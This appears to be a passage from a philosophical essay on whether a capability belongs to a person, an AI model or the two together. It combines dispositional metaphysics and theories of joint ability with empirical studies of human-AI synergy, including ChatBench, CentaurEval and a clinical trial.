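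We could try both kinds of experiment on the historian and her model. In the bottom-up experiment, we would secretly delete the saved note about the Red Sisters, or swap in a weaker model, and see whether the pair's translations changed. In the top-down experiment, we would switch the pair from transcribing letters to translating them and see whether activity inside the model changed.

The historian and her model would surely pass both tests, but so would the nephew and his model. Even the historian's internet router seems to pass, since unplugging it stops the translating and changing the task alters the traffic it carries. Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, argues that the rule alone can't settle whether cognition is extended, and raises the problem of "trivial extendedness". Roughly, a mechanism can extend into the environment in ways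 that nobody would call extended cognition.

The philosophers Michael Baumgartner and Wendy Wilutzky object that such experiments can't settle the matter even in principle. The top-down test is supposed to affect the part only by changing the whole activity. But the activity consists of what its parts do, so nobody can change it without also changing some of the parts. To make the pair translate a different letter, for example, the experimenter has to put a new photograph into the prompt, which acts on the model directly. The model's activity might then change because the model is part of the translating, or just because it received a new input. The results are the same either way, so choosing between these explanations takes something besides the experiment.

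*From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* defends the rule by arguing that something can sometimes be both a cause of a process and a part of it. When two things continuously affect each other, it argues, each can be part of the process through its effects on the other. That may be right for two people dancing together, but it is less clear that the defence covers the historian and the model, because they take turns, with pauses of several minutes.

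Biempica (2026), in *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, proposes applying the mutual manipulability test directly to people and AI systems. The bottom-up experiment alters the model's memory, context or training and looks for changes in the person's reasoning. The top-down experiment alters the person's goals or prompts and looks for changes in the model. The person and model count as an extended cognitive system only if they pass both tests and score highly on Heersmink's dimensions of integration. The proposal has no results yet.

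Requiring high integration would handle the cases of the nephew and the router. But each of Biempica's experiments changes one member of the pair and measures the other, whereas Craver's rule relates a part to the whole. Kaplan notes that experiments on a single level mainly test ordinary cause and effect. If the historian's prompts affect the model and the model's answers affect her reasoning, the two are coupled, which Adams and Aizawa never denied. A better experiment would measure what the pair produces, such as the number of letters it translates correctly.

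We can't use those scores to decide between the extended and embedded views either, because on both views the historian should fall from 18 letters to 2 when the connection drops and recover when it returns. The views differ on whether to say that she can translate the letters, as the extended view does, or that she can translate them using the model. Both descriptions attribute the capability to her rather than to the pair, which might hold it even if she and the model are two separate systems.

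## Which system holds the capability: the person, the model or the pair?

We can ask which system holds a capability without first settling where anybody's mind ends. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, approach the question through dispositions, a method that applies to electrical circuits as well as to people. They define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, and they argue that it belongs to an *agent-in-context* rather than to the agent alone. An agent-in-context is the agent together with some of its surroundings, such as tools, other people or the layout of a city.

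A person or thing can have this disposition to a very low degree. Someone who makes barely edible pancakes is still disposed to make pancakes, but a rock has no disposition to play tennis, because it doesn't play even badly. A capability requires reliable success, which is a higher standard, but we can work out what holds it in the same way.

### A battery, a wire and a socket

Barack and Jaegle give the example of a circuit made of a battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket. If you screw in a bulb, it lights, so the three parts together are disposed to light bulbs. The battery can drive a current, the wire can carry it and the socket can pass it on, but you can't light a bulb with only one or two of them. After checking all six smaller systems, they conclude that the disposition belongs to the whole.

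Roughly, a system holds a disposition if it shows that disposition when triggered and no smaller part of it does. The smallest set of parts that shows the disposition is the *minimal system*. A pair contains only two smaller systems to check, the person and the model. If neither the historian nor the model can translate the letters alone, but the two together can, then the pair is the minimal system.

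Before looking for the smallest system, we have to decide what belongs to the system and what belongs to its circumstances. In the example, the three parts are the battery, wire and socket. Barack and Jaegle treat the bulb as part of the trigger, since the circuit lights bulbs *if someone screws one in*. We could treat the socket in the same way and say that the battery and wire are disposed to light any bulb that someone connects through a socket. The circuit is the same, but the system that holds the disposition now has two parts. Similarly, we can say that the pair translates letters when someone hands it a letter, or that the historian translates them when someone hands her a letter and a working model.

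### Systems that get in their own way

Barack and Jaegle add a condition about interference. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a live wire that goes dead whenever it touches a charged battery. Philosophers call whatever causes this a *fink*. He also imagined a dead wire that becomes live on contact. Both cases are awkward for the view that having a disposition just means that a certain "if" sentence is true, because the live wire fails every test for being live and the dead wire passes.

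Barack and Jaegle keep half of the idea, that if something has a disposition, the matching "if" sentence is true of that thing *as it actually is*. Ordinary wires don't go dead on contact. Adding a device that makes them do so creates a different system, and that system's failure to conduct doesn't show that ordinary wires can't.

They infer that nothing can be its own fink (an *autofink*). If a system contained a part that always stopped a disposition from showing, the system would not respond when triggered. A system with the disposition would respond, so this one doesn't have it. The *autofink test* applies this reasoning to a proposed bearer of a disposition. You trigger the system without changing it, and if it doesn't respond when nothing outside is interfering, either it lacks the disposition or you have drawn its boundary in the wrong place.

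Barack and Jaegle then adapt the story of Otto. Their Otto has Alzheimer's disease but no notebook, and he is looking for a museum in Manhattan. He takes wrong turns, avoids the traffic and the East River, and gets there eventually because the streets form a grid. Notto has the same disease and a notebook, and he gets there much sooner. Wotto has lost his phone on a hike in the woods and can't find his car. Neither Otto nor Wotto has any aids, so Barack and Jaegle conclude that the ability to navigate belongs to Otto-in-Manhattan, not to Otto. They think any agent will fail if you take away enough of its context, so every agent alone is an autofink.

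That conclusion seems too quick, because someone can keep an ability without having the opportunity to use it, as a tennis player does without a racquet. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) discusses Ben, an excellent swimmer who is tied to a chair while a child drowns in a lake. Ben can't save the child, but he still knows how to swim. Wotto may likewise share Otto's modest ability to find his way around a grid by trial and error, but be somewhere without a grid.

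### What a plant needs

Barack and Jaegle raise a similar objection themselves and call it "profound". A plant is disposed to produce oxygen and needs carbon dioxide to do so, but carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant. Why, then, should a notebook or a street grid be part of the system that navigates? Searching for the minimal system doesn't answer the objection, because the search turns up everything the disposition needs to show itself, including carbon dioxide.

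They respond with a *specificity condition*. Something that a task requires belongs to the system only if it isn't present across types of task. Otto needs oxygen to navigate, but he also needs it to play tennis and solve equations, so oxygen is outside the system. Otto is present in all these tasks too, but they count him as part of the system from the start, because we can only ask which surroundings to include once we have picked an agent. They don't claim that the minimal system test and the specificity condition are together necessary or sufficient, and they expect some cases to cause trouble.

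A general-purpose language model looks like one of those cases. A program that only translated Frisian would satisfy the condition. But if the historian also uses her model for emails, travel plans and tax, the model is present across types of task, as oxygen is, so under the condition it isn't part of the system that translates. It is strange that her other uses of the model should exclude it from that system.

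Under Rupert's criterion for a cognitive system, by contrast, a mechanism is more likely to count as part of the system if it contributes to many kinds of task. The two views can be reconciled. If the model helps the historian with so much that it has become part of her, it belongs to the agent whom Barack and Jaegle take for granted, and the capability is then hers rather than the pair's.

The specificity condition makes more sense if it concerns what a thing contributes, not how often it is present, because the streets of Manhattan are still there when Otto stops navigating and does a crossword. Oxygen does much the same for the historian whatever she is doing, whereas the model supplies Frisian grammar for one task and tax rules for another. On this reading, the oxygen and the electricity supply are outside the system, and the model is inside it when working on a letter. This is a repair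 to Barack and Jaegle's condition, and it depends on how we describe the contribution. If we say only that the model predicts the next word, it does the same thing for every task.

The repair also removes an odd dependence on whether we treat the historian or the model as the agent. Barack and Jaegle define an agent minimally, as a rule for turning states and rewards into actions, together with whatever carries out the rule, so a language model arguably qualifies. If we take the model as the agent, the historian becomes part of its context. She is one of many millions of users and turns up for only a few types of task, so she easily passes even the original condition. Under that condition, we would get a system containing both of them if we started with the model, but only the historian if we started with her. The repaired condition gives us both either way.

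### What stays the same between tests

Harding and Sharadin faced a smaller version of the boundary problem when they chose to treat the software around a model as background. That software includes the tokenizer, which cuts text into fragments for the model to process.

Their *fixed-point* rule is that it makes sense to treat a feature as part of the model if it stays the same across all evaluations, and as a background condition if it varies. They leave tokenizers out of the model because researchers sometimes change them, and they accept that very elaborate software around a model may amount to a new model. They also regard the choice as largely a convention, which we should judge by its usefulness.

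They had software in mind, but the rule extends easily to people. If the historian and this particular model take part in every trial, both are fixed, and we are evaluating the pair. If a hundred people take turns with the model, only the model is fixed, and its users are background conditions, much like different prompts. If the historian translates with five different models, only she is fixed, and the scores measure what she can do with a model's help.

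Barack and Jaegle draw a similar distinction using the equation of a straight line, *y* = *mx* + *b*. Changing *x* moves you to another point on the same line, but changing *m* or *b* gives you a different line. Similarly, some changes in Otto's surroundings leave us with the same agent-in-context and others give us a new one. If every change gave us a new one, Otto with his notebook would be a different bearer in the morning than in the evening. Barack and Jaegle don't say which changes produce a new agent-in-context. The fixed-point rule suggests choosing what to hold fixed based on what we want to predict. A publisher who has hired the historian and pays for her subscription should hold both the historian and the model fixed, while a company about to release the model to the public should let the users vary.

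The fixed-point rule by itself includes too much, because the historian's desk lamp may also be the same in every trial. The minimal system test excludes the lamp, because the pair would do just as well with another lamp or none. So we can use the fixed-point rule to pick the candidates and the minimal system test to drop the ones that make no difference.

Barack and Jaegle go further and conclude that we can't compare the intelligence of agents in different contexts. They say a maths exam with a calculator is a different task from one without. They even infer that artificial general intelligence is impossible in the strict sense, because every system performs in some context. But this follows from how they define intelligence and doesn't limit how many useful things a model can do. They do allow comparisons on a fixed set of tasks with an agreed measure, which is all we need to compare a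 person, a model and a pair.

### Who can translate the parish accounts?

Suppose the historian moves on from the letters to the village's parish accounts, which are full of names and sums and use simpler Frisian. A publisher will accept any translator who gets at least 80% of the entries right. She gets 30% right alone with a dictionary, the model gets 55% alone, and the two together get 85%. Assume these are long-run rates, so luck plays no part. Only the pair meets the publisher's standard, so the pair holds the capability.

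Their separate scores of 30% and 55% add up to 85%. If she and the model never got the same entry right, and she always knew whose version to use, they could reach 85% without discussing anything. The capability would still belong to the pair, because neither would reach 80% alone. If their right answers overlap, some of the 85% must come from working together. The overlap affects how we explain the score but not who holds the capability.

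The threshold matters much more. If the publisher asked for 50%, the model could do the job alone. At 25%, the historian and the model could each do it separately, and at 90% nobody could. Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, treats group abilities as a matter of degree, with a cut-off that depends on the context and probably on the stakes. So we can't say who can translate the accounts without specifying how good the translation has to be.

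The second and third rows of the table each change one thing about the starting point. The last row keeps the better model and changes how the historian treats it. The threshold stays at 80% throughout.

| Case | Person alone | Model alone | Pair | Who holds the capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 55% | 85% | The pair |
| Better model | 30% | 90% | 92% | The model, and the pair only by way of it |
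| Different user | 10% | 55% | 50% | Not this pair, though the historian and the model still do |
| Better model, but the historian overrules it | 30% | 90% | 60% | The model |

In the second row, the provider has released a model that scores 90% by itself. Strictly, Barack and Jaegle's rule implies that the pair has lost the capability, because one of its parts has it. That is hard to accept when the pair's translations are better than before. Albertzart (2025), in *Joint Abilities*, makes the same point with two men, Adam and Bertrand, who carry a heavy table together. Sometimes, after a good night's sleep or a big breakfast, each could carry it alone. It would be odd if they lost their joint ability to carry the table on those days.

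Collins suggests a better way to describe such cases. Anna and Berta are journalists who each know of a different scandal, and together they could bring down the government. Carol knows of neither scandal, but the group of all three can also bring down the government, provided Carol doesn't interfere. So can humanity as a whole, though this is seldom worth saying. By the same reasoning, the historian and the better model can still translate the accounts together, but the pair has the capability only because the model does. We can identify who is needed by finding the smallest system that has the capability, though larger systems may have it too.

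Whether the person is needed can depend on the level of performance required. Barack and Jaegle imagine George, who in the year 3000 makes tool parts by pushing buttons. The machinery keeps running when he isn't paying attention, but it slows down, so it can make the parts without him but not at full speed. Likewise, the historian would be needed again if the publisher asked for 91%.

In the third row, a student who has never studied the village replaces the historian. The student and the model score 50%, slightly worse than the model alone, because the student changes some entries that were already right. This pair can't do the job, but the historian and the model still can, since they would score 85% if they worked together again.

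Whether the *model* can translate the accounts now depends on how we treat its users. If we treat them as background conditions, Harding and Sharadin's analysis again credits the model with the capability, because it would succeed with the historian and the student only failed to elicit it. A publisher who relied on that conclusion might hire the student and get a poor translation. When users differ this much, naming the user along with the model is more informative.

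The student might improve. Albertzart describes *iterated* abilities, which are abilities to acquire other abilities. Her example is that she can't recite Schiller's "Song of the Bell" but could learn it. Similarly, the student and the model may be unable to do the accounts together now but able to learn how, which would be worth finding out before dismissing the student.

We can also swap the model. If the historian scores 85% with any of three rival models, her choice of model matters little, and we can naturally say that she can translate the accounts with a good model. If her score fell to 60% with the other two, we would have more reason to credit this particular pair with the capability.

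### Masked or missing?

In the last row, the historian has the better model but doesn't trust it. Out of every 100 entries, the model gets 90 right. She overrules 35 of the right answers and corrects 5 of the 10 wrong ones, so the pair gets 90 − 35 + 5 = 60 right.

The model still has its capability, and the historian is masking it. A disposition is *masked* when it is present but something stops it from showing. The usual example is a glass packed in fluff, which is still fragile even though it doesn't break when struck. Harding and Sharadin say their imaginary content filter masks a model's harmful abilities in this way. An overconfident user can similarly mask a model's ability to give good answers.

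It is harder to say whether the *pair's* capability is masked or absent, because the interference comes from inside the pair. If nothing can be its own fink, as Barack and Jaegle argue, then the pair lacks the capability. But the philosopher Lauren Ashwell argues in *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) that if finks and masks exist at all, they can be intrinsic to the thing that has the disposition. One of her examples is a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin. You can safely swallow it whole, but it is poisonous even before it is peeled. Perhaps the historian's distrust is like the skin, and the pair could translate the accounts all along.

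But it isn't clear what peeling would involve here. The historian couldn't follow advice to stop overruling the right answers, because she can't tell which answers are right. If she accepted every answer, the score would rise to 90%, but that would only reveal the model's capability, since she would be staying out of the way like Carol. So if she overrules the model out of settled habit, the pair lacks the capability and the model's is masked.

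The answer is different if her distrust is temporary. Suppose she and the model normally score 92%, but this week she has read a false report that the latest update is full of errors. Their capability is then masked, and it should return once she learns the report was wrong. This distinction fits the fixed-point rule well, since a habit she brings to every trial is part of the pair and a week of unfounded worry is a background condition. Someone could find out which it is by testing the pair again next month.

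The idea of masking is easy to abuse, since anyone could excuse a failing pair by saying that its capability was hidden. It seems best to reserve the word for interference that could go away without either member gaining a new skill.

### Does a capability need a single mind?

So far we have assumed that a pair can hold a capability without being one cognitive system. Collins makes perhaps the best case for this, although she was writing about groups of people. Following the philosopher Carol Rovane, she counts a group as an agent only if there is a commitment to making its beliefs, preferences and so on fit together. The mob that stormed the US Capitol, as she describes it, had no such commitment, yet it was able to do what none of its members could have done alone. She also borrows an example from Barbara Vetter. If Hannah can play the piano and Jane can play the flute, then together they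 can play a duet, even if they have never met.

Collins gives three reasons to credit such abilities to groups. First, the outcome depends on how the members' actions fit together, which no member can secure alone. Second, a group can keep the same ability when its members' abilities change. If one person could no longer afford to fly and another learned to cut down trees, humanity could still make the planet uninhabitable. Third, we can explain the outcome better by citing the group's ability than by listing each member's abilities separately. On her analysis, a group can produce an outcome if and only if each member can act as part of a pattern that "will robustly secure" it.

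All three reasons seem to apply to the historian and her model, but Collins's groups consist of agents. Collins deliberately doesn't extend abilities to volcanoes or headache pills, so if a language model isn't an agent, her analysis doesn't strictly cover the pair. That matters less for capabilities, which don't require an agent. Kittle points out that we say many kinds of things "can" or "are able to" do something, including the human visual system, the United Nations and the ATLAS detector at the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists didn't need to establish that ATLAS had a mind before concluding that it was able to detect the Higgs boson, as they had hoped.

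Albertzart takes the opposite view, that a plurality of people has "potentialities, but not abilities". She argues that an ability is a power that an agent can choose to exercise. Two people aren't an agent, and it is hard to see how anyone could control an ability that they hold only together. On her account, a joint ability is a relation between individuals that gives each of them an ability of their own. Hanno can dance a pas de deux with partners of a certain height and weight, and this is a fact about him. But he can dance one *with Jane* only if she can dance too, so he loses that ability if she breaks her leg.

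On this view, the historian can translate the accounts with the model, and the pair has no further ability. Even this may overstate the model's role, because Albertzart restricts joint abilities to joint actions, which on most accounts require a shared goal and some awareness of what the other party intends. If the model has neither, the historian's ability is more like the ability to ride a bicycle, which she can use only when she has a bicycle.

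Albertzart also objects to relying on robust success. If 500 people who are hopeless at darts each have a 1% chance of hitting the bull's eye, the chance that at least one of them will hit it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Collins's analysis seems to imply that the group can hit the bull's eye. Albertzart thinks it can't, because the hit comes from the number of throws and not from a joint action. A language model could do something similar by writing 500 translations of a difficult entry. One might well be right, but that would be little use to a historian who couldn't tell which.

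We can agree with her about the darts without requiring a single agent. If someone asks the crowd for a treble twenty instead, the darts will land in much the same places as before. But if someone changes a sum of money in the accounts, the historian and the model will include the new sum in their translation. Harding and Sharadin's thin notion of trying requires this sort of response to changes in the task. The pair needs to be well organised to respond like this, but it doesn't need a will of its own.

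Albertzart's point about control is harder to answer, because a capability is what a system would reliably succeed at *if it tried*, and it is unclear who in a pair does the trying. Kittle criticises definitions based on trying partly because we ascribe abilities to many things that can't try. Albertzart mentions an alternative in a footnote. For abilities that don't involve agency, the philosopher Romy Jaster replaces the attempt with a trigger, and asks whether the thing succeeds in enough of the possible situations where the trigger is present. For the pair, the trigger could be that an entry arrives and both parties start work on it. Albertzart sets such abilities aside because her subject is moral duty, so her argument doesn't rule out a capability of this kind.

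Duty does seem to require more unity than capability. Collins argues that a group that isn't an agent can't make decisions and therefore can't have obligations, even if it has abilities. If every human being decided to halt climate change, each person would still control only their own decision, and humanity wouldn't have decided anything. Similarly, if the historian's edition turned out to be full of mistakes, the publisher could complain to her, or perhaps to the company that sells the model, but it would be pointless to complain to the pair. This may explain some of the reluctance to say that a pair can do things, since we usually expect to be able to hold whoever can do something accountable for it.

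A stable organisation seems to be enough for predicting what will happen. The historian and the model would succeed with the next set of accounts, recover from a badly worded prompt, and fall below 80% if either left. This doesn't require them to form one cognitive system, but it does require more than Collins asks for in her duet example. A historian and a model that have never worked together might each be able to play a part in a successful method without either having found it. They could become a capable pair, as Hannah and Jane could after rehearsal, but a publisher with a deadline would be right to treat them differently from a pair that already works well.

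## Do experiments show that a pair's performance can be predicted from its parts?

The historian's scores on the parish accounts are fictional, and they overstate how well pairs tend to do. Researchers have measured many people, AI systems and combinations of the two on the same tasks. On average, the combination does better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the two is better alone.

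Write H for the person's score alone, M for the model's score alone and P for the pair's score. Then:

augmentation = P − H

synergy = P − max(H, M)

Here max(H, M) is the higher of the two solo scores. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People got 55% right alone, the AI got 73%, and people who saw the AI's predictions got 69%. Augmentation, the gain over people alone, was 69 − 55 = 14 points. Synergy, the gain over max(H, M), was 69 − 73 = −4 points, so the AI alone did better than people using its predictions.

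The same researchers repeated the experiment with pictures of birds. The AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help, so augmentation and synergy were both 9 points. Evidently, you can't predict much about how well a person will do with an AI from the AI's accuracy alone.

### The average pair

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks scored in different ways, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. The pooled *g* was 0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy.

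Synergy depended on the task. It was −0.27 when people had to decide between fixed options and 0.19 when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. The figure for creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could easily be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Synergy depended even more on whether the person or the AI was better alone. It was 0.46 when the person was better and −0.54 when the AI was. In nearly all these experiments the person made the final decision, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. That would explain why the AI's advice led to synergy in the bird task but not in the hotel review task.

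Most of those systems were not language models. In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update that covers only generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the numbers, and checked small samples of the agents' work themselves. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, augmentation was 0.53. Synergy was −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Better AI has not made the average pair synergistic, which is less surprising given that a better model also raises the score the pair has to beat.

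Synergy was higher when the person and the AI divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks. This is only a hint, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments in which the work was divided may also differ from the rest in other ways.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the negative average. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the update tested the AI alone, and those may be unusual. Taking the higher of two noisy scores makes the baseline slightly too high, because the higher score is more likely to have been lucky. And the 2024 analysis leaves out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, where we would most expect to find a capability that belongs only to the pair.

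### The same parts, different results

We can't predict how a particular pair will perform from an average over many experiments, or calculate it from the person's and the model's solo scores.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, consider yes-or-no decisions in which the person and the AI each give an answer and someone then settles on a final one. For each case they record whether the person, the AI and the final answer were right, which gives eight possible patterns. It follows from their definitions that:

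P − M = (share of cases where the AI was wrong and the final answer right) − (share where the AI was right and the final answer wrong)

The same holds for P − H, with the person in place of the AI. The pair therefore has synergy only if it corrects more mistakes than it introduces, compared both with the person alone and with the AI alone.

A person's and an AI's solo scores don't determine how well they will do as a pair. Suppose the person alone gets 81 of 100 bird pictures right, the AI alone gets 73, and the pair always picks one of their two answers. If the AI is right only about pictures that the person also gets right, the pair can't score above 81. If they never make a mistake on the same picture, both are right about 54 pictures and exactly one is right about each of the other 46, so the pair could score anything from 54 to 100, depending on whose answers it picks.

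Campagner and colleagues also looked at seven sets of clinical data and described a "dominance trap", in which clinicians working with a much more accurate AI may stop correcting it, even when they would have been right.

In "freestyle" chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008, teams of a person and a chess program consistently won, although programs could already beat any human. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) simulated such teams by pairing Maia, a program that learned to imitate human players, with Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. Whenever the two programs disagreed about a move, a "manager" chose between their suggestions.

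Over 1,000 games against a third program, counting a draw as half a win, Maia alone scored 0.40 and Leela alone scored 0.35. Choosing between their moves at random gave a score in between. With a manager choosing between their moves, the team scored about 0.48 when the manager was a strong chess engine, 0.54 when it had learned from experience which player to trust in which positions, and 0.80 when it could simulate the rest of the game. The two players were the same throughout, so the differences in the team's score came from how their moves were combined.

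The strong engine could have scored 0.94 by playing its own moves at full strength. As a manager at that strength, it never raised the team's score much above 0.50. Shoresh and Loewenstein think it was too strong to manage this team well, because it evaluated each move as if an expert, rather than Maia and Leela, would play the rest of the game. When the researchers paired Maia with a much stronger Leela, neither the engine nor the trained manager produced any synergy.

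Something similar seems to hold for people and language models, though the work above involved neither. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), Riedl and Weidmann found that people's ability to solve problems alone is statistically distinct from their ability to solve them with an AI.

### When the model does better without its user

A randomised trial at Oxford found a striking gap between how well language models and their users performed. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024, while a control group used whatever other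 sources they liked.

When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. Synergy for naming the condition was therefore below −60 points, and there was no augmentation. Users often left out important details and didn't always adopt the model's correct suggestions.

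So the models' capability did not carry over to these pairs, though the models still had it. They could identify the conditions from a full description, but the users masked that capability because they didn't know which details mattered. The historian would have had the same trouble if she had described the Frisian letter to her assistant from memory instead of sending the photograph.

Medical scenarios are unusual because patients have to decide what to report. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested something closer to an ordinary exam. It used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a standard test for language models, and recruited 650 online workers for the main study. Each worker answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The workers earned ten cents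 for each right answer and could chat however they liked. Half had to try each of the nine questions alone before asking the chatbot. The researchers also put every question to each model 50 times without a user.

On mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 percentage points when each worked alone, but people with GPT-4o beat people with Llama by only 9 points, or 5 if the people had tried the question first. Someone comparing the models' solo scores would have expected the choice of model to make a much bigger difference to users.

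Chang and colleagues then tried to predict how often pairs would get each question right from how often people and models got it right alone. Their predictions correlated at 0.63 with the pairs' actual scores, or 0.55 for pairs in which the person tried the question first. Squaring these correlations shows that the solo scores account for about 40% and 30% of the variation in the pairs' scores. Some of the rest is noise, because there were only a limited number of conversations about each question. But if pairs had performed like the model alone, the model's solo score would still have correlated with theirs at around 0.9 despite that noise. The actual correlation was only about 0.45.

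In only 34% of the conversations, the user put the question to the model more or less as written, got an answer and submitted it. Chang and colleagues looked at over 300 conversations in which a user working with GPT-4o ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o had got right 50 times out of 50. The model gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer. Users had often asked a slightly different question, for example by leaving out a number that the problem depended on.

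Pairs also sometimes correctly answered questions that the models almost never got right alone. In nearly half of those successes, the user's way of asking led the model to the right answer. In the rest, the user chose correctly even though the model had not reached the right answer. With Llama, pairs beat the model on 44% of questions and did worse on 39%. With GPT-4o, they beat it on only 15% and did worse on 57%. ChatBench therefore mostly supports the claim that a strong model's capability carries over to its users only in part. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the person adds nothing, because the low average hides cases where users corrected the model's errors.

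Those models date from 2024, but a similar gap appeared with newer ones. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave biology novices several models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. Participants could use the models together and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Yet the models alone often beat the novices using them.

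This is very large augmentation with negative synergy. It looks like the nephew's tax reply, where the model holds the capability and the person gets the benefit. On tests where the model does better alone, there is no sign that the novice contributed anything the model lacked, though he may have contributed to particular answers. Motivation may also have mattered, since most participants on the written tasks were paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers.

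In both the Oxford trial and the biology study, the model did better alone, but only one found that it helped its users. Someone who knew only that a model scored far above its users could not have predicted whether it would help them.

### Tasks chosen so that the model would fail

In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) built programming tasks designed to require both a person and a model. They draw on Hutchins's work on distributed cognition and treat the pair as the unit to measure.

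Luo and colleagues started from ordinary programming problems and made them harder for models by adding vague requirements, diagrams, poorly documented old code and obscure business rules. They also added tedious work that a person would struggle to finish within the hour allowed. They kept a task template only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of its test versions and each of several leading models solved at most 10%. The models scored low in the experiment because the tasks were chosen this way, so their scores shouldn't be treated as a finding about what models can do.

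The participants were 45 computer science students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. The main model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025.

| Condition | Who did what | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | The participant worked without any AI | 17 of 90 (18.9%) |
| Model alone | Copilot worked without any human input | 3 of 450 (0.7%) |
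| Model with minimal help | A researcher stepped in when the procedure broke down but gave no help with the problem | 13 of 450 (2.9%) |
| Pair | The participant used Copilot freely | 28 of 90 (31.1%) |

Synergy was 31.1 − 18.9 = 12.2 points. Augmentation was the same, because the selection of tasks almost guaranteed that the person alone would do better than the model alone. The improvement was largest on the hardest tasks, where people passed 2 of 30 alone and 7 of 30 with Copilot, although these are small numbers.

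The model processed about 2.2 million tokens (fragments of words) per task in the pair, compared with 0.5 million alone. When Luo and colleagues gave the model ten tries at each task on its own and counted any success, it still passed only 3.1%, so the participants must have contributed something besides extra attempts. The model contributed ideas too, since about half of the participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that it proposed.

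Of these experiments, CentaurEval comes closest to showing that a pair holds a capability neither part has. But its pairs failed more than two tasks in three, so they can't do such tasks reliably. If having the capability meant completing 80% of the tasks, the person, the model and the pair would all lack it. If 30% were enough, only the pair would have it, though with so few trials its true success rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 41%. A more convincing case would need a narrower kind of task on which pairs nearly always succeed and each part alone nearly always fails.

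Luo and colleagues also accept that whether a task needs a person depends on the model. Coding agents have improved a lot since the summer of 2025, and a current one might pass many of these tasks alone. The pair could then score higher but no longer show any synergy. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Oxford trial, ChatBench or CentaurEval with models from late 2026, so their results come from pairs that hardly anyone would form now.

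*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) offers some evidence from slightly newer models, though for groups rather than pairs. It reports that groups of people and AI agents averaged 87.8 on a creative search task, while groups made up only of Gemini 2.5 Flash or only of GPT-5.1 averaged about 65. Groups that mixed the two models averaged only 72.8, so the people seem to have added something beyond the variety that a second model brings.

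### Testing the same pair again

Showing that a pair has a stable capability requires testing the same person with the same model many times. None of these experiments really did that. Each CentaurEval participant did two tasks with Copilot, and each ChatBench worker discussed nine questions with a chatbot in one sitting.

The 31% pass rate in CentaurEval could mean that each of the 45 pairs had about a 31% chance of passing any task. It could also mean that 14 pairs could always do such tasks and the other 31 never could, since 14 pairs passing two tasks each would also produce 28 passes. In the second case, those 14 pairs would hold a capability that the average doesn't show. By the fixed-point rule, these experiments evaluate a model across a population of users, not any particular pair.

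Pairs may also change over time. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition, and only 3 of those examined how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial.

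Feedback seems to matter, at least when the AI also explains its answers. Synergy was −0.31 with explanations but no feedback and 0.30 with both, although the uncertainty range for the second estimate includes zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them might explain the result. Still, people may need to find out when an AI is wrong before they can make good use of its reasons. The historian had two years to learn when her assistant was wrong, but a participant who does 30 trials without feedback can't learn this. Berger and colleagues conclude that the usual experiments underestimate what people and AI can achieve together.

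The biology study came closer to repeated testing, because ten of its participants worked on tasks for two months, alternately with and without models. But they could choose among several models, and the selection changed partway through, so the same person was not always paired with the same model.

*Out of sync* (2026) followed student teams that kept the same kind of AI teammate for five weeks. At first, teams with an AI designed to be supportive rated their collaboration lower than teams with an AI designed to help with the thinking, but by the end they rated it higher. A one-session study in the first week would therefore have ranked the two designs in the opposite order from the final ratings. However, the teams were rating how well they worked together, and a team can come to enjoy working with an AI without getting better at the task.

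## How would one evaluate pairs instead of models alone?

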